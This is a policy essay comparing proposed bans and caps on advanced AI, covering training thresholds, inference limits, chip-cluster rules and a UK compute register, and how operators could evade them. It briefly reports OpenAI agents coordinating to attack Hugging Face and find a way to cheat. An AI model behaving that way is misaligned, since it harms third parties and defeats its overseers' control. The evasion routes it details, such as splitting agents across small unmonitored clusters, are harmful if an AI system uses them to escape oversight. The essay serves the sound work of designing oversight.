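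MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP. It caps further training of a finished model at 10^23 FLOP, including for models that predate the agreement. A run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that the code uses only approved techniques. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, so hobbyists are unlikely to exceed it by accident.

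*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same main limit but applied it to more activities. Countries would prohibit developing, possessing or using any system trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and would regulate systems above 10^21 FLOP. The treaty would also ban human-level AI, however little computation its training took, so it would cover Cases S and C without relying on the threshold.

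The two American bills set higher thresholds. Stan reports that Sanders and Casar's bill would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has clear rules. Unlike the ban on superintelligence, this pause is temporary, and companies could later resume work under a charter from the department. Roll Call adds that they would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release.

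Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, S. 2938 in the U.S. Congress, doesn't ban training, even above its threshold of 10^26. Developers above that threshold must take part in the government's testing programme before they deploy a system, or pay at least $1 million a day. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* welcomes this requirement because the government would learn about the most advanced systems before their release.

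| Proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it | Does it restrict running existing models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | 10^24, or 10^23 for further training | Prohibits training | No |
| MIRI's draft | 10^22 | Requires approval and monitoring of training | No |
| Miotti | 10^24 | Prohibits development, possession and use | Yes |
| Miotti | 10^21 | Regulates development and use | Yes |
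| Sanders and Casar | 10^25 | Pauses work until the new department has rules | Apparently not |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | 10^26 | Requires testing before deployment | Only if the developer gives outsiders access |

The proposals would treat DeepSeek-R1, whose training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, differently. MIRI's draft would ban repeating that training run but let people keep using the model. Miotti's treaty would also ban using it. Neither American threshold would apply to it. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement puts the number above 10^25 FLOP at about 30, starting with GPT-4.

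The proposals also count operations differently. MIRI's draft uses the actual number or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer gains nothing by switching to 8-bit operations. Hawley and Blumenthal count integer operations as well as floating-point ones. Miotti's treaty counts 32-bit operations but gives no conversion from the 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic that most developers now use, so the limit is open to dispute.

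A fixed threshold also becomes less strict as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen threefold each year. After four years at that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as good as one that takes about 8 × 10^25 FLOP today. They set the limit slightly below the computation used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, partly to leave a buffer against such progress. They also add restrictions on research. Without those, a limit on training would only slow improvements in quality.

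### The presumption about unauthorised training

Under MIRI's draft, countries presume that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, and they may respond to credible evidence of such attempts. They should normally start with measures such as sanctions, but may use cyberattacks and military strikes as a last resort. Without the presumption, a government running a secret training project could claim it was only building a translation model, and nobody could prove otherwise until the model was finished.

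The presumption may apply even to small runs. The article on training requires approval for any run above 10^22 FLOP and allows only listed techniques, and both rules arguably count as limits the article describes. If so, a laboratory that secretly tried an unlisted method at 2 × 10^22 FLOP would be treated the same as one that trained a giant model. The wording gives no way to rebut the presumption. This is harsh on laboratories that make an honest mistake, though the agency can exempt activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles in advance.

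The presumption doesn't cover an operator who starts a million copies of a permitted model, because that breaks no training limit. The presumption therefore makes a secret attempt at Case Q much easier to act against than a public attempt at Case C.

### What an operator may still do

MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing AI models, and its notes give running existing versions of ChatGPT as an example of a legitimate use. The draft doesn't require anyone to retire a model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, so many permitted models would be better than anything a developer could now train within the limit. Scher and colleagues argue that it would be infeasible to stop people from using models whose weights are already public, but feasible to stop large modifications to them.

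An operator could therefore take the best model available when the agreement took effect and run as many copies of it as its chips allow, or run it as fast as they can. It could also give each copy more time to think, better instructions, tools and stored notes, and organise the copies into teams. None of this changes the model's weights, so none of it counts as a training run.

A developer may also train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone, and the draft doesn't specify whether successive runs on the same model count together. A hundred runs of just under 10^22 FLOP would together come close to the main limit. An inspector could argue that a planned series counts as one training run, since the definition includes repeated rounds of self-play.

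### Whether research on organising agents is restricted

Better ways of organising agents would do more for Case C than better training methods. Article VIII of MIRI's draft restricts research that "would materially advance toward ASI" or make the agreement harder to verify. The article lists four kinds of research: improved training of general-purpose systems, training methods that evade monitoring, better ways to make AI chips, and better chip designs. Research into making 100,000 agents cooperate as well as ten do now is not one of them.

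The list only gives examples, though, so a regulator could argue that the team's discovery falls under the general rule. There is support for this in the notes to the article. According to the notes, the prohibition would need to cover all research that might make AI more capable, including advances in "algorithms used in inference". This is the closest Scher and colleagues come to answering the question, but the answer is only partial, because the phrase could mean a faster way to calculate the next token or a program that assigns jobs to agents. Elsewhere they advise governments to regulate interactions between AI agents "as the capabilities come online", but they list this as a preparatory step, not as a rule in the agreement.

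The draft's exemption for prompting probably doesn't settle the matter either, because it belongs to the definition of "methods used to create frontier models", a phrase that Article VIII never uses. The team could better defend itself by pointing out that Article VIII encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, if it doesn't advance general abilities. The team could describe its work as software for coordinating agents that look for new drugs. But much of that software would also coordinate agents that look for weaknesses in a bank, so a regulator would have good grounds to disagree.

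The agency could remove the doubt by adding the coordination of agents to the list. Its head can change the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. Somebody would also have to notice the problem. The draft lets the agency test models that developers train under the new limits, and its notes mention that a new prompting method could make an old AI perform much better. But the article doesn't give the agency the same right to test old models. Even if the agency found that an old model had improved, lowering the training threshold would not make that model weaker.

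Miotti's treaty handles this better in one respect. It requires a review of the main threshold every year, because new prompting techniques will reduce the computation needed for a dangerous system. The treaty also bans possession and use, so lowering the threshold would make some existing models illegal. Businesses could then lose a model they depended on because somebody else had found a better way to use it.

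### How much performance extra inference buys

A simple way to get better answers from a model without training it further is to ask it the same question many times and take the most common answer. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that its R1-Zero model solved 71% of the problems in a mathematics competition with one attempt each, and 87% when DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each problem. Another way is to make the model think longer. In 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues added the word "Wait" whenever their model was about to stop, which raised its score on the same competition from 50% to 57%.

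The gains usually shrink as the computation grows. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, and 88% with 172 times as much computation. That is about five percentage points for each tenfold increase. With the extra computation, it used around 57 million tokens per puzzle. The philosopher Toby Ord told 80,000 Hours that this is roughly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

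Two experiments from 2026 also found modest gains. In one, longer thinking may have made Claude Opus 5.0 somewhat better at AI research. In the other, the teams of agents that rebuilt pandoc improved more slowly as they grew.

Inference can also replace some training. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that several techniques could reduce training computation by a factor of ten by using 10 to 100 times as much inference. On tasks where this works, an operator who used 100 times the usual inference on a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match a model trained with 10^25. But a cluster that could run 500,000 ordinary copies could run only 5,000 that each use 100 times as much computation.

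A training limit therefore doesn't fully cap quality either, because anyone with enough chips can use extra inference to get slightly better results on some tasks. The extra inference is unlikely to turn a human-level model into Case Q, since it doesn't help with problems where the model never comes up with the necessary idea. It is more likely to give an operator the equivalent of the next model or two.

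### Ord's analysis of inference scaling

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) asks what happens if AI companies put most of their additional computation into running models instead of pretraining them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he compared pretraining to sending an employee through school and university, and inference to giving that employee more time to do the job. He thinks the consequences depend on whether companies use the extra inference to serve customers or, internally, to train the next model.

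If they use it for customers, Ord expects several changes, some of which would make a ban easier to enforce. Publishing or stealing a model's weights would matter somewhat less, because only someone with a lot of chips could get the model's best performance. The first human-level models would also have less impact. If each copy needed 100 times the usual inference to reach human level, the cluster in the earlier example could start with 5,000 human-level workers instead of 500,000, and each might cost more than a person's salary. Governments would have more time to react before anything like Case C appeared.

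Other changes would make enforcement harder. A large training run needs thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, so it usually takes place in a few large data centres that are hard to hide. Copies of a model that work separately can run in different places, and Ord expects less need for power-hungry data centres. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the first version of his paper, said that rapid inference scaling would also undermine regulation that relies on training thresholds. By October, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* said only that it might.

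The more cautious version seems right for a ban. A threshold still identifies the models with the greatest potential and stops a developer from making a much better one. But it can no longer show how capable a system is, because two operators with the same model may get very different results. Ord pointed out in the interview that OpenAI had begun to charge ten times as much for its top tier, which ended a period when everyone could use the same AI for about the same price.

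The effects of inference on governance are less clear if companies use it inside the laboratory. At one extreme, it could start a cycle of amplification and distillation, in which a model thinks at length and its successor learns to give the same answers directly. MIRI's draft limits distillation, but its treatment of amplification is uncertain. A developer could use 10^26 FLOP to have existing models write excellent worked solutions, then train a new model on them with just under 10^24 FLOP. Writing the solutions changes no weights, so it isn't a training run. Inspectors would have to see the training data before approving the new model's training run, so they could refuse, but they would need to recognise that producing the data had taken a hundred times the permitted computation.

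### Why a permanent ban leaves a larger gap than a pause

The stock of chips can grow only a limited amount during a pause of a year or two, but under a permanent ban operators can keep adding hardware to run the permitted models. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. The table starts with 100,000 agents and assumes that the model and the share of the world's chips used to run the agents stay the same.

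| Annual growth in computing power | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 120,000 | 160,000 | 260,000 |
| 40% | 200,000 | 540,000 | 2.9 million |
| 130% (2.3-fold) | 530,000 | 6.4 million | 410 million |

At the highest growth rate, the number of copies in Case C would pass the 300 million in Karnofsky's argument in less than ten years, without any new model. That rate probably couldn't last that long, because it would require building more factories and power stations. But even growth of 40% a year would multiply the population by nearly 30 in ten years. The number of agents that can work together effectively might grow more slowly, unless operators found better ways to coordinate them.

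Accumulating chips does less to increase speed, because adding chips to one copy stops making it faster beyond a certain number. Large further gains would need new kinds of chip, and MIRI's draft restricts research on those. However, some existing models already write at the speed of Case S, so an operator could reach that speed on the day the agreement took effect. The gap widens over time mainly for collective superintelligence.

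How long each proposed halt lasts therefore affects how much its threshold has to achieve. Sanders and Casar's pause might end before hardware changed much, and the new department could then write rules about running models. MIRI's agreement has no end date, and Scher and colleagues think the halt may need to last for decades. They provide for a review every three years, which is often enough to detect growth in the number of agents, provided someone is counting them.

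### Known models and controlled chips

A supporter of training limits can reply that a frozen model is well understood, because its developer has watched it work for many customers and has a long record of its mistakes. People who maintain banks and power stations can use the same model to look for weaknesses and repair them. A new model would make everyone start again, but under a permanent ban the attackers' model never gets better, so time may favour the defenders.

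This argument works well for systems that people keep using in roughly the same way. It is weaker for new arrangements and untried scales, because years of experience with separate chatbots are little guide to how 100,000 copies would behave on one project. OpenAI knew its own models well and still did not expect 1,200 agents to find one another and attack Hugging Face.

The second defence is that MIRI's draft controls chips as well as training. It would require countries to move all but small clusters into monitored facilities, track every new AI chip from the factory onwards, and switch off hardware that inspectors can't verify. The United States and China could also jointly limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. If they froze production at its current level, after growth of 2.3-fold a year, and chips lasted five years, the total stock would level off at a little under three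 times its present size. Old chips would then wear out as fast as new ones arrived. Case C would grow from 100,000 agents to fewer than 300,000, instead of 410 million.

A limit on chip production would therefore do far more than any training threshold to restrain collective superintelligence over several decades. But MIRI's draft makes the limit optional, and either country could block it. The limit's stated purpose is to stop a country from stockpiling chips, leaving the agreement and quickly building a superintelligence, not to restrict how many copies run while the agreement holds. The draft would also allow "modest expansion for approved applications", which could include running more agents.

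Scher and colleagues write that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe through inference, or substantially automate AI research, controls have to cover inference as well as training. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for inference alone to bring superintelligence much closer. That judgement looks doubtful at the end of 2026, since Claude Opus 5.5 needs less than half as much computation as the best human experts to get the same results on some AI research tasks. Scher and colleagues expect controls on inference to be more invasive, because checking that nobody is creating a new AI is much easier than checking what an existing one is working on.

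## Limits on how AI systems are run

To restrain Cases S and C directly, a law has to limit how people run AI systems as well as how they train them. It could cap the computation a system uses each second, the speed of each copy, the number of copies that work together, or the size of unmonitored chip clusters. A government could use a register of computing capacity to see who could run a large population of agents, although the register itself would not limit anything.

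| Instrument | What an inspector counts | Who can observe it | Test case it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on FLOP per second for one system | Computation behind each output | Owner of the chips, or a regulator through meters in the hardware | Case C, but only with a very low cap |
| Cap on serial speed | Tokens per second from one copy | Provider, or any customer with a clock | Case S |
| Cap on coordinated copies | Copies working on one project | Provider, if it knows which copies work together | Case C |
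| Rule on chip clusters | Computing power and memory of connected chips | Inspectors | Neither, though it locates the hardware for both |
| Register of computing capacity | Capacity that each customer uses | Provider and government | Neither, though it may reveal Case C |

None of these instruments covers Case Q. One copy of a model with a trillion active weights, writing 10 tokens a second, would use only about 2% of the arithmetic capacity of one H100.

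### A cap on computation per second

In the chapter *How to not build AGI* of *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes two hard limits on computation. The total computation behind any AI output, including training, could not exceed 10^27 FLOP, and a running system could not exceed 10^20 FLOP per second, the full speed of about 100,000 H100s. Companies would also have to report the computation of any model above 10^25 FLOP in total or 10^18 FLOP per second. Aguirre wants to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, but accepts that the limits might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems.

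Cases S and C would both remain legal. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, so it needs 74 billion FLOP per token. If the agents of Case C ran on a model of that size at 10 tokens a second each, they would use 7.4 × 10^16 FLOP per second, as would the 2,000 copies of Case S. The cap is more than 1,300 times that. It would rule out Amodei's 50 million geniuses thinking at ten times human speed, who would need almost four times the limit on the same model. It would also rule out the 300 million copies in Karnofsky's argument, which would need 300 times the limit on his assumptions.

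A much lower cap could cover Case C, but only if the law added the agents together. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* does this with a "compute causal graph", which contains every computation that could have changed a given output. If one agent's message influences another agent's answer, the computation behind the message counts towards the answer's total. The agents of Case C therefore count as one system, whoever owns them. The copies in Case S don't work together, so they count separately.

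The graph stops wherever a person has significantly changed the input. That makes sense when a novelist rewrites a chatbot's draft, but it would also let an operator divide a large group of agents by paying editors to rework the messages between teams. The definition can also overstate the rate of computation, which it measures as the computation behind the next output divided by the time since the last one. If 2,000 agents spend a day on a report, and another agent reads it and replies within a second, the whole day's computation is counted in that second, and the rate exceeds 10^20 FLOP per second. Averaging the rate over a month would solve this.

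For a system that runs steadily, Aguirre suggests using the speed of the whole cluster as an approximation. Cluster speed is far easier to measure, but using it counts computation for unrelated customers as if it were all one system. Some data centres already have more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, so an ordinary chatbot service that used all of one would exceed the cap.

Aguirre would enforce the limits partly through the chips. Each chip could contain a meter that allows a set amount of computation before a new licence is needed. A "governor", by default the company that sold the chip, would issue the licences and could switch off a model by withholding them. Chips could also be designed to connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of clusters. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that a developer could evade a limit on individual chips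 by splitting a training run into smaller ones. The work of agents would be even easier to split up, because much of it already comes in separate pieces.

### A cap on serial speed

A limit on tokens per second for each copy directly targets Case S. A limit of 100, about ten times the human pace, would rule out Case S and the 750-token-per-second service for GPT-5.6 Sol, but would allow the standard services that write at 70 or 80 tokens per second. An inspector could easily check compliance by buying access like any other customer and timing the answers.

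Tokens are a poor measure of thought, however, because newer models such as GPT-6 Astra use far fewer of them for the same task. A model could also follow several lines of thought at once and write out only the best. A regulator could avoid both problems by timing systems on a standard set of tasks.

Building the speed limit into hardware would be cruder than setting it in software. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let its technical agency restrict the memory bandwidth of chips, though the purpose is to distinguish inference from training. If speed rises with the cube root of bandwidth, as Epoch AI estimates, slowing a copy from 500 tokens a second to 100 would mean cutting bandwidth by a factor of 125. This would also greatly reduce the number of copies the chips could serve. A software limit avoids this problem, but whoever controls the chips may be able to remove it.

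### A cap on coordinated copies

Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon already count the tokens in each request and limit how much each customer can use. In May 2026, Anthropic's highest standard tier allowed 4,000 requests a minute. If each agent in Case C made one request a minute, the group would need 25 times that allowance. A government could set this kind of limit by law, for example by requiring a licence to run more than 1,000 copies on one project.

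Copies can be hard to count because an operator can pause one, save its memory and load another in its place. In this way, 100,000 agents could take turns on hardware that runs 10,000 at a time. Limiting each project's total tokens per second would avoid arguments about whether a paused copy counts.

Either limit works best when the operator is a provider's customer. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and judged 13 of them adequate against a user with few resources. Only three were adequate against a user with the resources of a state, and none against a state that ran the models itself. Rate limits gave partial protection against such a state, but they largely depend on a provider that wants to enforce them. OpenAI itself ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so a limit on customers would not have stopped them.

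### MIRI's rule on chip clusters

Hardware is harder to hide than software. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared, monitored facility. Chips count as one cluster if they meet any of these conditions:

- They are in the same place.
- The links between separate machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total.
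- Their owners have networked them to perform workloads together.

Three servers with eight H100s each would therefore count as one cluster if they were in the same building. The version on the If Anyone Builds It website counts only computing power. The newer draft also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the memory of 16 H100s. Five of Nvidia's current chips, with 288 gigabytes each, would exceed that.

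Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 chips partly because a cluster that size cost about $500,000 in 2025, which few individuals could afford. Such a cluster would also take about two years to reach the banned training threshold. A lower limit would be harder to enforce. They think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with 10,000 chips, but that finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The limit of 25 gigabits per second is above the speed of internet connections outside data centres.

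These reasons mostly concern training, and 16 chips can run far more than a hobby project. Together they perform about 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second. If a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 uses 30% of that capacity, the cluster produces

1.58 × 10^16 × 0.3 / (2 × 37 × 10^9) ≈ 64,000 tokens a second

That is enough for 6,400 copies at 10 tokens a second.

Memory lowers this figure. All 671 billion of R1's weights, at one byte each, take up 671 of the 1,280 gigabytes. The other 609 gigabytes hold the text that the copies keep in view, at about 70 kilobytes per token. If each copy keeps 128,000 tokens in view, as an agent on a long task might, only 67 copies fit. The chips have to read everything in memory at each step, which takes about 24 milliseconds, so each copy writes at most 41 tokens a second. Together they write at most about 2,750 tokens a second, equivalent to 275 copies at human pace.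 With short texts, the limit is again close to 6,400.

By the same arithmetic, Case C needs between 250 and 5,800 H100s. If they were all in one building, it would have to be a monitored facility. But the operator could spread them over many sites with 16 chips each. A training run is hard to divide this way, but agents only need to exchange text. Even if 6,400 copies sent everything they wrote to the other sites, they would need about 2 megabits per second, less than a ten-thousandth of MIRI's limit.

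The rule would still cover these sites, because their owner has networked them for joint work. But they look like small, lawful clusters that nobody monitors, so inspectors would probably have to rely on a whistleblower or an intelligence agency to find out that they are linked.

Case Q might not even need to be split up. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fits on 13 H100s.

### What chip monitoring would find

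Scher and colleagues would monitor declared facilities with inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors could rerun some of the work to check. These measures are meant to detect prohibited training. Running 100,000 agents on an existing model would be permitted.

Some of the methods would even leave Cases S and C possible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests joining 128 chips by fast links, with only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection can carry text but not the data that a large training run must exchange. In the earlier example, 128 H100s could run up to 51,000 copies, so two such groups could together run Case C, passing messages over the slow connection. Davies and colleagues' idealised system also had 128 chips,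 and it could run one copy faster than Case S requires.

Other methods could support a cap on copies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes re-running parts of a declared workload on trusted chips and looking for chips that use more power than the declared work needs. To re-run an agent's work, an inspector would need the text the agent received, including any messages from other agents, and could then see which agents were working together.

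A data centre could show that it hadn't done a prohibited training run by showing that too few of its chip-hours were unexplained. This argument doesn't work for limits on how AI systems are run, however, because a violation could take far fewer chip-hours. A training run of 10^24 FLOP takes several hundred thousand H100-hours, but running 1,200 copies of a model like R1 for four hours, long enough for the Hugging Face agents to find a way to cheat, would take at most about 300. Rounding errors in a large data centre's records could easily hide that amount.

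### The British register of computing capacity

ControlAI's draft bill would require companies to report who has computing power, but it doesn't limit the amount anyone may use. It defines "compute" as the capacity of hardware designed or configured mainly to speed up AI work. The Home Secretary, Britain's interior minister, would designate the companies that provide this capacity, giving priority to those with a large share of the national supply, and publish a list of them.

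Each designated company would keep a register of customers, showing who they were, how much capacity they had and, as far as the company knew, what they were using it for. The Home Secretary could ask to see it at any time. The company would also send the Home Secretary regular reports of its total capacity, any major changes, and the share held by each customer above a certain proportion. Any provider, designated or not, would have to report a suspicion that someone was using its capacity to commit an offence under the bill.

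The returns could easily miss Case C. If the minister set the reporting proportion at 10%, a company with 100,000 H100s would have to report only customers with more than 10,000 chips. Case C needs at most about 5,800, and its operator could split them among several providers. The full registers would reveal more, because they record each customer's identity and the minister could compare them. A fixed number of chips would be a better trigger for the returns than a share of the provider's capacity.

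The register also has a gap where the danger may be greatest. A provider has to list the people to whom it makes capacity available, which arguably doesn't include itself. An AI company that ran 100,000 agents in its own data centre would report the building's total capacity, but not necessarily how much of it the agents used. The minister could send inspectors with the power to test the company's AI systems without letting the company record the tests, but would need some reason to send them.

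The UK government won't back the bill but remains open to narrower measures against national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). The register could be one of these measures, since it doesn't depend on any definition of superintelligence.

### Telling a population from a crowd

A popular AI service may run a million copies of a model at once for unrelated users. To enforce a cap on coordinated copies without restricting this use, the provider has to be able to identify 100,000 copies that are working together. It can compare accounts, payment details and instructions, but none of these is conclusive. A million people might use one travel app, whose developer has a single account and gives every copy the same instructions. Communication between copies is better evidence, and a provider can detect it when text written by one copy keeps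 appearing in what other copies read.

Even a good test would produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to one coordinated group. A test that flags 99% of the group and 0.1% of everyone else would flag 990 accounts correctly and about 10,000 wrongly. The provider could reduce the false alarms by looking for large sets of accounts that exchange text with one another, since innocent accounts flagged by chance would rarely form such a set.

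An operator can also make one population look like many customers. Identity checks help against false names, and a US export rule in the Federal Register already requires certain buyers of AI chips in China to screen their remote users. But if an operator splits a population evenly across five providers, each sees only a fifth of it, and somebody has to combine their records. If the operator runs a publicly available model on privately owned chips, no provider sees any of the population.

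### Precedents for adding up separate holdings

Commodity regulators have faced a similar problem for decades. The United States limits how large a position one trader may hold in contracts for goods such as wheat, partly to prevent anyone from cornering the market. A trader could evade the limit by splitting a position across ten accounts, so the regulator, the CFTC, adds some accounts together. In general, traders must count every account whose trading they control and every account in which they own at least 10%. They must also count the positions of anyone they have expressly or implicitly agreed to act with. The Hedge Fund Journal's *Recent CFTC Rule Changes* describes a later addition covering "substantially identical" trading.

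Tests like these would sort out many groups of agents:

| Arrangement | Test that adds the agents together |
|---|---|
| One company with ten subsidiaries, each running 10,000 agents | Control or ownership |
| 1,000 companies with 100 agents each, working on one project under contract | Agreement |
| 1,000 companies whose agents hire one another in an open market | Probably none |
| A million unrelated customers of one provider | None |
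| A million unrelated users of one travel app | Possibly the app developer's control |

The table has one clear failure, the open market, and one possible false alarm, the travel app. Aguirre's causal graph would cover the market, because the graph depends on whether the agents influence one another and not on who owns them. Identical behaviour would be a less reliable test, because two law firms might give the same model the same instructions without exchanging a message.

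For the travel app, commodity markets suggest an exemption. Under CME Group's *Position Limits*, an exchange adds accounts together by default, and traders must file to have them treated separately. The app's developer could likewise file evidence that its users' copies don't share information. This puts the burden of proof on the company that knows how the system works. Exemptions can also limit the weight given to ownership. The law firm Cadwalader (2016) explains that American regulators loosened the ownership test to make common control the main reason for adding positions together. An investor with 10% of each of three AI companies would probably deserve similar treatment.

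The comparison with futures trading is imperfect. A futures exchange records every contract traded on it and can express each trader's position as a number, but nobody has a complete record of running AI agents, and an operator can start thousands in minutes.

An AI treaty could limit the number of agents without counting them, using a method from arms control. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. Inspectors could then count missiles and check that a sample carried no more warheads than the attributed number. An AI treaty could attribute 400 copies to each H100, the higher figure from the earlier example, so an operator with 250 H100s would count as running 100,000. This wouldn't require access to anyone's conversations. But it would greatly overcount agents working with long texts, since one H100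 can run only about 17 of them at human pace. Operators with many separate customers would also need an exemption.

### Privacy and the cost to ordinary users

Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests intrudes on people's privacy more than monitoring a training run does. Keep the Future Human replies that regulators could receive only measurements of computation, without access to the data or the models. That is a good answer for caps on FLOP per second or on speed, but it doesn't work for a cap on coordinated copies, because the total amount of computation doesn't show whether the copies communicate with each other.

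A law could reduce the intrusion by having providers search their own records and report only large groups of agents. Many already keep such records. Ansari found that OpenAI normally stores logs for 30 days to detect abuse, and that Google's standard period is 90 days. But OpenAI has agreed to retain nothing for some customers. A law would have to override those agreements, at least for customers large enough to run thousands of agents.

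A cap on coordinated copies would directly affect few ordinary users, because almost nobody needs 1,000 copies on one project. A speed limit would affect every programmer who pays for a faster service, and perhaps live translation too. Regulators could reduce that burden by exempting small models and licensing particular uses, but the speed limit would still be the hardest of these caps to justify, because it is hard to show that fast copies serving separate customers are dangerous.

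### More efficient models under a fixed cap

Like a training threshold, a limit on computing power weakens as models become more efficient. Ansari argues that the cost of inference is falling even faster than the cost of training. If the computation per copy fell by two-thirds each year, the 16 H100s that now run 6,400 copies would run more than 500,000 after four years. A cap on the number of copies would not loosen in this way, though each copy might become more capable.

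MIRI's draft would restrict research into more efficient models and let the head of its agency lower the cluster limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The research restrictions would be hard to leave out. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how many past innovations developers could have made under various limits on computing power, and concluded that such limits alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

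Lowering the limit also has a drawback, because chips are improving. Aguirre expects even a fixed limit to cover smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually single chips. Lowering it to keep up with better models would cover privately owned computers sooner. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.
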